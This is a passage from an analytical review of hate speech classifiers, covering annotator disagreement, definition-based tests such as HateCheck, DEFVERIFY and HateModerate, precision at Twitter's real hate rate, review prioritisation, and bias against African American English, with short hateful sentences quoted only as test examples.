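|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | More effective | 64.73 | 64.54 | 66.01 | +1.28 |
| Favourable | Less effective | 78.03 | 77.93 | 78.21 | +0.18 |
| Unfavourable | More effective | 92.26 | 91.91 | 92.25 | −0.01 |
| Unfavourable | Less effective | 90.41 | 90.09 | 90.40 | −0.01 |

Traits also helped more when the labels included a middle category, when there was more training data, and when the same combinations of traits appeared in training and testing. Heavy disagreement in the training data made traits less useful, which is awkward for perspectivism. A model may need fairly clear labels to learn how groups differ, and it can use that knowledge only on posts where they differ.

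Cai and Zafarani then built a classifier that relies on the text and uses annotators' traits mainly when its prediction is uncertain. It improved most on heavily disputed posts, but the traits could make it worse on posts where annotators were unanimous. Overall, it gained 0.16 or 0.32 points on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, depending on the underlying model. Describing the annotator in a prompt to an untrained language model was unreliable, with changes from −2.24 to +1.78 points.

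The new classifier improved more on a second dataset, of offensive comments, gaining 2.27 and 4.16 points. Cai and Zafarani attribute the larger gains to the dataset's small size and its many disputed comments. Another possible reason is that the same 262 annotators appeared in training and testing, so a distinctive set of traits could have helped the model identify an annotator from the training data. In the Measuring Hate Speech tests, none of the test annotators had appeared in training.

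The same doubt applies to the best result in favour of demographic traits. Zhang and Çöltekin report that combining several traits raised F1, a measure that balances precision and recall, to 0.725 for individual hate speech labels. A model that learned each annotator separately, without traits, scored 0.608. But while the researchers used different posts for training and testing, the same annotators could appear in both. With seven traits per person, some combinations probably belonged to a single annotator. The comparison also lacks a model trained on everyone's individual labels from the text alone, which would show how much the traits added.

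The May 2026 results support a limited version of the first position. Shuffling the traits removed the gain, so annotators' traits are related to how they label. But in the clearest case, knowing the traits raised the score only from 65 to 66, so they are far from reliably predicting any individual's view. Members of the same group also disagree, for instance about reclaimed slurs. Annotators' beliefs might predict their labels better, given the correlations that Sap and colleagues found, but Cai and Zafarani used demographic traits.

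Individual labels are still useful to a company that wants one rule for everyone, because they show which posts people find hard to judge. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) uses them to mark the quarter of posts with the most disagreement, then tests whether software can pick out such posts for human review. A classifier's confidence is a poor substitute for annotator disagreement. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that confidence can be highest on posts that divide people, such as satire and coded language, so a company that sends reviewers only low-confidence posts may never show them the contested ones. Alipour and colleagues found that almost half of the disputed cases on Reddit had involved an automated decision.

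## Does a trained classifier follow the definition behind its labels?

A classifier learns from labels, and neither its training nor the usual test, on labelled posts held back from training, compares those labels with the definition. If the annotators misread the definition, or the posts are an unusual sample, a classifier that copies those faults will score well. Researchers who want to know whether a classifier follows a definition have to test it on other material.

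### Words as shortcuts

For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 3,728 short English sentences whose correct label is easy to see, and grouped them into 29 tests. They chose the material after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people who work on online hate at British, German and American organisations. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, such as "I hate immigrants", and the other 11 contain similarly worded but harmless ones, such as "I love immigrants". Most sentences appear once for each of seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. The researchers left out humour because there is no broad agreement about when a joke is hateful. Their annotators agreed almost perfectly on the labels, with a kappa of 0.93.

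The researchers tested two classifiers built on the language model BERT and two commercial products, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja.

| Test | Correct label | BERT classifiers and Perspective: share correct | SiftNinja: share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred of a group | Hateful | 89–99% | 8% |
| Direct threats against a group | Hateful | 76–100% | 5% |
| Swearing with no target | Not hateful | 98–100% | 100% |
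| Neutral mentions, such as "I live with two [members of a group]" | Not hateful | 21–84% | 100% |
| Praise of a group | Not hateful | 22–54% | 100% |
| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | Not hateful | 16–33% | 80% |
| Denials, such as "No [member of a group] deserves to die" | Not hateful | 4–13% | 96% |

SiftNinja's high scores mean little, because it called almost everything harmless, including direct threats. The other three classifiers recognised open hatred and let ordinary swearing pass. But they flagged most sentences that put violent or insulting words near a group's name, even when the sentence defended the group. They did worse than random guessing on the last two tests.

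A classifier can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of hate because of how researchers collect posts. Davidson and colleagues, for instance, sampled only tweets that contained a term from a list of hateful words. In a collection like that, a group's name may appear mostly alongside abuse, so treating the name as a sign of hate is usually right. Sentences in which "no" reverses the meaning are too rare to correct this. A classifier that relies on a word that tends to accompany the label, instead of on what makes a post hateful, is using a shortcut. The posts held back for testing come from the same search, so the shortcut works on them too, and the usual test doesn't expose it.

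Some apparent errors on these sentences may come from a difference in definitions. Röttger and colleagues labeled the sentences by their own definition, which lists protected groups. The list doesn't include professions, so "Artists are parasites to our society" is labeled not hateful. Davidson and colleagues' definition has no such list, and the sentence is hate speech under it. A classifier trained on their tweets may be following their definition when it flags the sentence.

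### Checking classifiers against their own definitions

*DEFVERIFY* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) adjusts the correct answers to fit the definition behind each dataset. It first splits the definition into nine components, such as which groups are covered and whether slurs count, based on criteria that Khurana and colleagues proposed in 2022. The researchers then record whether the definition includes, excludes or doesn't mention each component.

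They then trained a classifier on the dataset and tested it on 2,968 labelled sentences, most of them from HateCheck. Each sentence is tagged with the components it involves, so the researchers could change its correct label to match the definition. They added insults that don't target anyone's group. They also added attacks on men and white people, because HateCheck covered only non-dominant groups. Because the sentences are simple, the researchers expected a classifier to get roughly 80% or more right on any component that its definition settles. When it scored lower, they searched the training posts for related keywords to look for possible causes.

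Davidson and colleagues' definition covers only three of the nine components: inciting violence, inciting hatred and insulting a group. Classifiers trained on their tweets met the expectation for violence but did only moderately well on the other two. They also labelled only about half of the added offensive statements as offensive. Khurana and colleagues had no expectation for the remaining components, such as target groups and slurs, because the definition doesn't mention them. The small number of failures therefore doesn't show that the dataset is good, since a definition this vague is hard to violate.

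When the researchers removed all tweets labelled "offensive" from the training data, the classifiers recognised more hatred and more group insults. One explanation is that the original workers had put the "offensive" label on posts that the definition counts as hate speech, which fits how they labelled many insults to women. But removing those tweets also raised the share of hate speech in the data from about 6% to at least a quarter, and classifiers usually learn a common label more easily than a rare one. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

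The other five datasets had gaps too, and the keyword searches suggest reasons for some of them.

Waseem and Hovy's checklist covers racism and sexism, but classifiers trained on their tweets did badly on both and labelled most of the racist sentences as sexist. The word "black" appeared in only 64 training tweets, and annotators had marked 11 of them as racist. Fewer than 1% of the tweets mentioned trans people, and only two of those had the label "sexist".

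DynaHate is a dataset of posts that people wrote to challenge a classifier. Under its guidelines, attacks on white people do not count as hate speech, but classifiers trained on it flagged them. Of the 1,140 training posts containing the word "white", 746 were labelled hateful, and many of the posts with that word proclaimed white superiority. The classifiers had probably learned to associate the word with hate without learning who was attacking whom.

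The Measuring Hate Speech corpus counts men as possible targets, but classifiers trained on it mostly missed attacks on them. Only 120 of the 528 training posts that mentioned men were labelled hateful. The labels were also inconsistent. One post calling men trash was labelled hate speech, while two others were not. Facebook's staff had argued over the same phrase in 2019, but they had a written rule that settled it.

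These searches show what is in the training data, but not which words a classifier relied on. The test sentences are also shorter and tidier than tweets, so a classifier might recognise attacks in real tweets that it misses in the test. Even so, a company could hardly trust a classifier that fails on sentences this plain. It also couldn't choose a dataset by its definition alone, because when Khurana and colleagues tested each classifier on the other datasets, classifiers did no better on those with definitions similar to that of their training dataset.

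### Rules with almost no examples

A platform's rules are far more detailed than a research definition. Facebook's public policy on hate speech contained 41 guidelines in November 2022, and *HateModerate* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used them to test four detectors. The guidelines are grouped into four tiers, starting with the most severe. They keep the old distinction between "filth" and "filthy". Comparing a protected group to filth falls under Tier 1, while calling its members filthy falls under Tier 2.

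Graduate students in computer science searched existing datasets for hateful posts that matched each guideline, aiming for at least 200 per guideline. This was easy for some guidelines. For mockery of hate crime victims, the student at first found very little, because hardly any posts contain the words "hate crime", and searched for terms such as "lynching" instead. For a Tier 4 guideline against offering services to change people's sexual orientation or gender identity, the students found three examples. The researchers filled such gaps with sentences written by students or generated by the language model GPT-3.

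Other students then checked whether each post matched its guideline, and the researchers discarded any post that a checker thought didn't match. They also added harmless posts that resembled the hateful ones, for a total of 7,704 examples. Before the discards, the checkers gave the same answer about 90% of the time on the hateful examples, but agreement measured by alpha was modest, at 0.521. Most posts did match, which lowers alpha. This alpha measures agreement about whether a post fits a particular guideline, not about whether it is hateful.

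The four detectors were Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, and two open models, one from Cardiff University and one from Facebook's researchers. All four date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are historical results.

| Tier | Typical content | Hateful posts missed, average of four | Harmless posts flagged, average of four | OpenAI: missed | OpenAI: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
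| 1 | Violence, dehumanising comparisons | 34% | 47% | 22% | 31% |
| 2 | Insults, contempt, disgust | 34% | 52% | 30% | 24% |
| 3 | Calls for segregation or exclusion | 59% | 38% | 50% | 27% |
| 4 | Conversion services, blaming a group for COVID-19 | 52% | 36% | 46% | 17% |

The detectors missed more than half of the calls for exclusion, which can be polite. One example says that pregnant women should not be promoted because they will go on maternity leave. It contains no slur or swear word, but it breaks Facebook's guideline on economic exclusion. Raising Perspective's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 reduced false positives in every tier, but Perspective then missed 90% of Tier 3.

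None of these detectors was Facebook's own moderation system or had been trained on the 41 guidelines. Their failures therefore show that a general hate speech detector can't stand in for a particular platform's policy, not that the detectors departed from their own definitions. For example, one guideline forbids admitting to intolerance, but Perspective did not flag a post whose author called themselves racist because they had grown up white in America. The post fits the wording of the guideline, but many readers would take it as criticism of racism, and a detector trained on other people's labels can't learn that Facebook forbids it.

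Some of the examples are doubtful as well. Zheng and colleagues report that all four detectors failed on about half of the examples about conversion services. The example they quote says that gay people can be "cured" with the right therapy. It is hateful but offers no service, so it arguably doesn't break the guideline on conversion services.

A retraining experiment gives better evidence that classifiers miss posts because their training data lacks matching examples. The researchers trained a model on nine public datasets and DynaHate, then trained it again after adding those of their own examples that did not come from DynaHate. The table shows how many examples in DynaHate matched each of a selection of guidelines.

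| Guideline | Examples in DynaHate | Hateful posts missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services to change sexual orientation or gender identity | 3 | 74% | 25% |
| Economic exclusion | 7 | 47% | 2% |
| Admitting to intolerance | 8 | 54% | 2% |
| Comparison with certain objects | 17 | 50% | 0% |
| Comparison with filth | 72 | 5% | 3% |
| Comparison with insects | 123 | 48% | 42% |
| Violent speech | 189 | 5% | 2% |

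The four guidelines with the fewest examples were among the six with the highest failure rates at first, and they improved most. The number of examples isn't the only factor, since the model still missed 42% of comparisons with insects. The improvement on the rarest guidelines may be exaggerated, because GPT-3 supplied many of the new sentences and the researchers split them at random between training and testing. The model could therefore have learned to recognise both the rule and GPT-3's phrasing.

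Data from real tweets supports the same explanation. For HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues compared the groups that academic datasets focus on with the groups that people attacked on Twitter, in eight languages and four countries. Detection was better where the two matched more closely (a correlation of 0.76), but not significantly better where researchers had labelled more posts. With only 12 points of comparison, this is suggestive at most. The largest mismatch was in political hate, which was much more common on Twitter than in the datasets. But Twitter's policy did not protect political groups, so a classifier that missed attacks on them would have been applying the policy correctly.

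### Hate speech at its real frequency

Hateful posts make up 69% of HateCheck and 62% of the examples built from Facebook's guidelines, but they were far rarer on Twitter. Tonneau and colleagues' 2026 audit, which used 540,000 labelled tweets from a single day, found that an average of 0.29% of tweets were hateful under Twitter's policy, ranging from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French. HateDay had put the figure at 0.7%, partly because it counted political hate. Even at the lower rate, users posted about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in the eight languages studied.

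A classifier that found 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would be far better than any described so far, but it could still have low precision simply because hateful posts are rare.

| Share of posts that are hateful | Hateful posts flagged, per 100,000 posts | Other posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 5%, as in Davidson and colleagues' dataset | 4,500 | 950 | 83% |
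| 0.29%, as on Twitter | 261 | 997 | 21% |

The classifier is the same in every row, but on Twitter about four in five of the posts it flagged would be harmless. To reach 50% precision there, it could wrongly flag at most about 0.26% of harmless posts.

Real classifiers did much worse than this imaginary one. The audit tested Perspective and up to five of the most downloaded open models for each language, and found no threshold at which any of them had both high precision and high recall. At lower thresholds they caught more hate but also flagged many harmless posts, and at higher thresholds they missed most of the hate.

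The researchers summarised each model's results with average precision, which is roughly the model's precision averaged over all levels of recall. A model that scored tweets at random would get about the share of tweets that are hateful. The best English model got 0.11, compared with about 0.002 for random scoring. The best results were 0.31 in French and only 0.02 in Turkish. These figures are uncertain because the random sample of 30,000 English tweets contained just 58 hateful ones.

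Tonneau and colleagues had earlier used the same measure, average precision, to compare kinds of test data. Across the models in HateDay, it was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on real tweets. They rightly concluded that the usual tests greatly overestimate how well models work in practice, but the drop from 87.2% to 9.4% isn't all due to harder posts. Random scores would get almost 70% on HateCheck, because more than two-thirds of its English sentences are hateful, and less than 1% on the HateDay tweets.

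Posts that were offensive but not hateful were the largest source of false positives in the 2026 audit. They made up 38% of the 0.5% of tweets that the models scored as most hateful. The audit's other figures imply that fewer than three in ten of these top-scored tweets were hateful, so offensive posts accounted for between 40% and 55% of the false positives. Many of the other false positives quoted or mentioned hate speech without endorsing it, or were unclear without more context. Davidson and colleagues set out to separate hate speech from offensive language in 2017, but nine years later widely used classifiers still confused them. This confusion matters more on Twitter than in a typical dataset because offensive posts there far outnumber hateful ones. In HateDay, the ratio ranged from 2.5 to 1 in French to 19 to 1 in Portuguese.

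The audit also tested GPT-5.1, a large language model that received a definition of hate speech with each tweet. It found most of the hateful tweets but flagged far too many others, perhaps partly because its instructions were broader than the rule the annotators followed. The instructions covered "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, while the annotators looked for direct attacks and the promotion of violence. The instructions also listed age, caste, disability and serious disease, which do not appear in the audit's summary of the annotators' rule. If GPT-5.1 followed its instructions and flagged a mildly negative tweet about old people, the result could therefore count as a false positive. The audit doesn't report how many errors arose this way, so it can't show how well GPT-5.1 would have applied Twitter's policy itself.

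Twitter's own enforcement followed its policy no more closely. Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter or the users had removed the rest, and the researchers couldn't always tell who had removed a tweet. Hateful tweets were removed only slightly more often than other tweets, whereas scams were removed 29 percentage points more often. Tweets with explicit calls for violence were no more likely to be removed than other hateful tweets.

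### Ranking posts for human review

A classifier that can't be relied on to remove posts may still help reviewers choose which posts to read. When Tonneau and colleagues sorted the tweets in each language by the classifier's score, about half of the hateful ones were in the top 3.2%. They argue that platforms should use classifiers to flag posts and let human reviewers decide what to do with them. They think hate speech stays online because companies spend too little on review, not because the technology can't find it.

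The ranking makes hateful tweets easier to find but still leaves many tweets to review. Reviewers would find about one hateful tweet in every 22 in the top 3.2%, compared with about one in 345 in a random selection. But 3.2% of a day's tweets in the eight languages is around 3 million. Checking them would take nearly 12,000 reviewers working eight hours a day, under the audit's assumptions that a reviewer checks 100 tweets an hour and that three people check each tweet.

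Prioritising widely seen tweets reduces the work of moderation. Two-thirds of hateful tweets received no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, while the top 11% received 80% of all such engagement with hate. The researchers therefore simulated a system that ranked tweets by hate score and early engagement. With the staff Twitter reported for 2023, it prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue for English and 7.9% for all eight languages together, both below the maximum fine under the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act, which is 10% of global revenue.

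The simulation overestimates the reviewing work, since few platforms have three people check every post. It also overestimates the results, because it ranks tweets by their engagement in the first ten minutes and then measures success by that same engagement. A real system would have to predict which tweets people will engage with later, and it couldn't undo the engagement that had already happened.

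The simulation also assumes that reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they see, and it doesn't count the harmless ones they remove by mistake. With 21 harmless tweets for every hateful one, reviewers who wrongly removed 5% of the harmless tweets would remove about one harmless tweet for each hateful one. A majority vote among three reviewers would cut that error rate to below 1% if they erred independently. But tweets rank near the top because they resemble hate speech, so reviewers are likely to be wrong about the same ones. Agreement among the audit's trained annotators reached a kappa of only 0.50.

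The case against automatic removal is strong, at least for the publicly available classifiers in the audit. Platforms also have private models and can use information the researchers lacked, such as a user's history. Human review is the better option because reviewers can apply the written policy and consider context, while the classifier only has to rank likely violations near the top. More money alone would not necessarily solve the problem. With the reported staff, reviewers would reach between about 1% of hateful tweets in Spanish and 25% in German, and reaching 80% in all eight languages would cost 16.6% of revenue.

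Whatever the review budget, no reviewer applies the policy to posts that rank too low, so the classifier still decides what happens to most posts. Its mistakes on these low-ranked posts follow patterns. In HateDay, annotators had disagreed more often about the hateful tweets that scored outside the top 1%. In seven of the 12 samples, gender-based attacks were more common among these missed tweets than among hateful tweets overall, although Twitter's policy had named gender as a protected category since 2015.

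## Why are posts in African American English flagged more often?

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English that many Black Americans speak and write. It has its own grammatical rules, such as leaving out "is" in "She at the library". In 2019, two teams found that classifiers flag tweets in AAE more often than tweets in the English typical of white Americans. Later tests have found the same gap in newer software, including language models.

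### How researchers infer a tweet's dialect

Twitter does not record its users' race or dialect, so *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) and *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) both inferred them with a statistical model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had published in 2016. The model's creators matched about 59 million tweets with location data to US census figures on the racial make-up of each writer's neighbourhood. The model learned from these which words are typical of Black, white, Hispanic and Asian neighbourhoods, and it estimates how much of a new tweet's language belongs to each group. Researchers usually count a tweet as AAE if the estimate for the Black group is at least 80%, and as "white-aligned" if the estimate for the white group reaches the same threshold.

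A model that identifies AAE by vocabulary does not reliably identify Black authors, because many Black Americans do not write in AAE and some people who do are not Black. Using such a model to compare how often dialects are flagged can also be circular. If a word such as the n-word both helps the model recognise AAE and triggers a hate speech classifier, the comparison is partly between tweets with and without that word.

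### From labels to wrongly flagged posts

Sap and colleagues studied the 2017 dataset and a set of about 100,000 tweets that Founta and colleagues published in 2018. They calculated the correlation between each label and the estimated share of AAE in a tweet.

| Label | Correlation with AAE, 2017 dataset | Correlation with AAE, 2018 dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (2018: "hateful") | −0.06 | 0.14 |
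| Offensive (2018: "abusive") | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Neither (2018: "none") | −0.41 | −0.31 |

Annotators mostly associated the dialect with rudeness rather than hate speech. No single word explains this, because almost all the correlations held when the researchers tested each word in turn by leaving out every tweet that contained it. The exception was the correlation with "hateful" in the 2018 dataset, which fell to 0.05 without tweets containing the n-word spelled with a final "-a", the form that many Black Americans use among themselves.

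They then trained a classifier on each dataset and counted its false positives. Here are their rates as wrongly flagged posts per 1,000.

| Label wrongly given | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive (2017 dataset) | 463 | 90 |
| Abusive (2018 dataset) | 260 | 45 |
| Hate speech (2017 dataset) | 8 | 38 |
| Hateful (2018 dataset) | 17 | 8 |

These rates are per 1,000 tweets that annotators had not given the label in question. Most such tweets are harmless, but the count for "offensive" also includes some that annotators had called hate speech. The figure of 463 is also uncertain. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, 2020) divided the 2017 dataset in the same way and found only 49 harmless AAE tweets to test on. Their classifier, which had the same design, wrongly labelled 38% of the non-offensive AAE tweets offensive, rather than 46%.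 Either figure is several times the white-aligned rate.

The effect on users depends on what a platform removes. If it removed everything its classifier labeled offensive, it would wrongly remove about five times as many posts in AAE as white-aligned posts. If it removed only hate speech and tolerated offensive content, as Twitter said it did in 2015, the classifier trained on the 2017 dataset would wrongly remove more white-aligned posts. This reversal occurs only in tweets collected with a list of hateful terms, not in ordinary tweets.

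### Five datasets and two keywords

Davidson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, then applied the classifiers to ordinary tweets by users who wrote mostly in AAE (1.1 million tweets) or mostly in white-aligned English (14.5 million).

| Training data | Label | AAE tweets given it | White-aligned tweets given it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy's checklist | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
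| Waseem's activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 2017 dataset | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 2017 dataset | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Golbeck and colleagues | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Founta and colleagues | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Founta and colleagues | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

The only label applied significantly more often to white-aligned tweets was "racism" in the classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's data, which applied it to fewer than 1% of tweets in either group.

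The gap may arise because the two groups of users choose different words. The n-word with "-a" appeared in 2.25% of the AAE tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones, and "bitch" appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison among tweets that shared one of these words. Most gaps shrank and a few reversed. For example, among tweets with the n-word, the classifier trained on the 2017 dataset labeled 58% of the AAE tweets and 65% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech.

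They conclude that the disparities tend to persist, but their figures suggest a different pattern for the two datasets that separate hate from offensive or abusive language. Classifiers trained on these datasets gave tweets with either keyword one of the two negative labels about 99% of the time, regardless of dialect. Only the choice between the two labels varied with dialect. That choice sometimes matters a good deal. The classifier trained on the 2018 dataset labeled 7.4% of AAE tweets containing "bitch" as hateful, compared with 2.7% of white-aligned tweets containing the word.

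The two words also explain only a small part of the overall gap. The classifier trained on the 2017 dataset gave a negative label to about 22% of all AAE tweets and 8% of white-aligned ones, a difference of 14 percentage points. Even if it flagged every tweet containing either word, the words' greater frequency in AAE would account for only about 3 of those points, so the rest must come from other words and expressions.

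### Telling annotators about the dialect

Sap and colleagues also ran an experiment on annotators. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, to judge 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. One group saw only the tweets. A second also saw each tweet's estimated dialect, and a third saw the writer's likely race, inferred from the dialect. Five workers in each group judged every tweet. The table shows how often they answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

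| Question | Tweet only | With dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does it offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first group are statistically significant except the fall from 26.9% to 23.2%. The tweets were the same, so the extra information must have changed the answers.

But the instructions for both informed groups also said that the n-word ending in "-a" and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. The experiment therefore tested the effect of information about the writer and this guidance together, and the guidance alone might have caused much of it. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment also can't show which answers were right.

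### Could the flagged tweets really be worse?

A higher flag rate does not prove that a classifier is wrong. If people who write in AAE posted more abuse, an accurate classifier would flag their posts more often. Sap and colleagues explicitly assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than another.

Hate speech is so rare that a real difference in how often people post it is a weak explanation for the gap in "hate speech" flags. The classifier trained on the 2017 dataset labeled 49 of every 1,000 African American English (AAE) tweets as hate speech, compared with 19 of every 1,000 white-aligned tweets. Tonneau and colleagues' audit of a day on Twitter found about 3 hateful tweets per 1,000. The audit used a narrower definition and more recent tweets, but AAE users would have to post hate speech at around ten times that rate to explain a gap of 30 per 1,000. Offensive language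 is much more common, so this argument does not settle whether the "offensive" flags are errors.

Sap and colleagues also applied their classifiers to tweets by survey participants who had stated their race, so dialect did not have to be inferred. Of these participants, 374 were African American and 3,184 were white. The classifier trained on the 2017 dataset gave tweets by the African American participants an average probability of 20.0% of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for white participants. On tweets sorted by inferred dialect, the averages were 38.7% and 18.5%. The gap remains when race is self-reported but is smaller, as one would expect if many of the Black participants seldom write in AAE.

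Swearing doesn't seem to explain why posts in African American English are flagged more often. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) counted expressions from a dictionary of Black American usage in tweets, film reviews and interviews, then scored the texts with Google's Perspective and other software. The top fifth of tweets with none of these expressions scored 0.25 or higher on Perspective, while the top fifth of tweets with at least one scored about 0.55 or higher. Leaving out texts with swear words made no significant difference.

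The dictionary used to measure dialect works poorly for speech. Black speakers in the film reviews and interviews used its expressions no more often per sentence than other speakers did, so it must include many phrases that everyone uses. The tweets are better evidence because the expressions were more common in those written in African American English.

To rule out differences in topic, researchers can write the same message in both dialects. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) did this for 20 messages and tested whether 19 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, labeled each version toxic. Eighteen models labeled the African American English (AAE) versions toxic more often, and the average gap was 9 percentage points. All 19 also rated the AAE versions as angrier, though the difference was statistically significant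 for only nine.

Neither topic nor errors in inferring the dialect can explain these results. But Törnberg created the AAE versions by applying features from a linguistic inventory, such as "ain't" and "gon'" for "going to", and real messages may contain fewer of these features. Törnberg also asked the models about toxicity without giving them a written policy to apply, so the study doesn't show how many posts a platform would remove.

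### Where the bias enters

Word lists affect which AAE tweets get into a dataset. Davidson and colleagues explain that AAE is over-represented in the 2017 dataset because some of the Hatebase terms used to collect it are common in AAE and also very common on Twitter. Xia and colleagues found that annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in the dataset's test portion offensive or hateful. The share was 71% in the 2018 dataset, whose makers started with a random sample and then added tweets containing listed terms. If the rest of the 2017 dataset is similar to its test portion, a classifier trained on it sees only about 240 harmless AAE tweets among some 18,000 training examples, so it has little chance to learn that the dialect's ordinary words are harmless.

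But lists of slurs are only part of the cause, because toxic-bert, a widely used model, has the same bias. Its developers trained it on data from a public competition in detecting toxic comments, not on tweets chosen with Hatebase. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested the model on 10,000 tweets in each dialect. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English, and the average "identity hate" scores were 0.046 and 0.005. AAE tweets were more likely to score above the threshold at every setting except the extremes.

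The median AAE tweet scored only about 0.05 for toxicity, so a minority of high-scoring tweets raised the average. Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless and did not control for swearing, so some of those high scores may be correct. He suggests that AAE is rare in the training data and that the model learned to associate unusual language with abuse. Both this rarity and the over-representation of AAE in the 2017 dataset would leave a model with too little harmless AAE to learn from.

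Annotators who do not know the dialect mislabel posts. One tweet in the 2018 dataset, "Retweet if you fuck with this!!!!", was labeled toxic, although in AAE the phrase means "if you like this". Nearly half of that dataset's annotators were in Venezuela, and Davidson and colleagues question whether all of them understood English well enough. Knowledge of racism does not seem to prevent such errors, since the classifier trained on activists' labels labeled AAE tweets sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones. Annotators' racial attitudes may also affect their labels.

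A definition can depend on a distinction that nobody can make. The 2017 researchers meant to exempt everyday in-group use of the n-word, but their workers had to guess who was speaking. Workers who were unsure could choose "offensive" instead of "hate speech", which helps explain why AAE is associated with "offensive" and not with "hate speech" in that dataset. A classifier trained on their labels still marked 58% of AAE tweets containing the word as hate speech. The exemption had kept many in-group uses from being labelled hate speech in the training data, but the classifier had not learned to recognise such uses reliably.

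It is harder to show that classifiers amplify the bias in their labels. Xia and colleagues see amplification in the false positives, because the classifier flagged AAE tweets that even the annotators had considered harmless. This does show that the classifier relies on something associated with the dialect. But when 97% of a group's examples are labelled offensive or hateful, any imperfect classifier is likely to flag many of the other 3%. Sap and colleagues' classifier missed only about 1% of the AAE tweets that annotators had labelled offensive or hateful. Together, the two studies' figures imply that it flagged between 96% and 99% of all AAE tweets in the test, so on this dataset it seems to have roughly matched the annotators' rate rather than raised it.

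### Attempts to remove the bias

Xia and colleagues tried to make a classifier ignore dialect. In their design, one part of the program turns a tweet into a set of numbers, a second predicts the label from those numbers, and a third, the adversary, tries to predict the dialect from them. The adversary practises, and then the first part adjusts its numbers so that the label remains predictable while the adversary can only guess. Training minimises

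α × (error in the label) + (1 − α) × (distance of the adversary's answer from 50%)

with α set to 0.05, so most of the weight is on hiding the dialect.

On the 2018 dataset, this method reduced the share of non-abusive AAE tweets wrongly called abusive from 20.9% to 17.7%, while overall accuracy fell by about one point. On the 2017 dataset, that error rate rose from 38.3% to 42.6%, but there were so few tweets to test that a handful of errors could account for the rise. The method never hid the dialect completely, and pushing it further made the classifier much less accurate. It also makes it harder to apply a policy that exempts in-group speech, because it is designed to remove dialect, one of the few clues in the text to who is speaking.

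*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared several other remedies on the 2018 dataset. One trained the main classifier alongside a second that was given only the dialect estimates, to discourage the main one from relying on them. Another kept only the third of the training tweets that were hardest for a model to classify. The researchers also tried correcting the labels. They used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English, and if a classifier classified the rewritten version as harmless, they changed the original's label from toxic to harmless. This changed 954 labels, or 12% of the AAE tweets marked toxic.

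| Remedy | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | Tweets by African American users flagged | Tweets by white users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Second classifier for dialect | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

The last two columns use tweets by people who had stated their race. Correcting the labels worked best, but it closed only about a third of the gap between the two groups. Training on the hardest tweets reduced flags for both groups but left the gap between them almost unchanged.

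The success of relabelling is further evidence that the labels cause part of the problem. Zhou and colleagues checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84% of them. They warn against using the method in practice, partly because GPT-3's training data probably contained little AAE. Its translations could also decide whether a tweet was offensive, when they were only meant to help test that. For example, GPT-3 rewrote the n-word as "guy" in a tweet about someone who needed anger management. That is right if the writer is using the word as Black Americans often do among themselves, but it would hide the insult if a hostile outsider had written the tweet. For real datasets, Zhou and colleagues recommend hiring annotators who speak AAE.

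A platform could instead require a higher score before it flags a post in AAE. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, 2026) object that making a system less sensitive to a dialect also leaves its speakers less protected. The objection holds for abuse written in AAE, such as threats between two AAE speakers. It matters less for racist attacks from outsiders, who would mostly write in other varieties of English and face the usual threshold. Sabadin and colleagues did not measure the trade-off for AAE, so the size of the loss is unknown.

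### Language models as moderators

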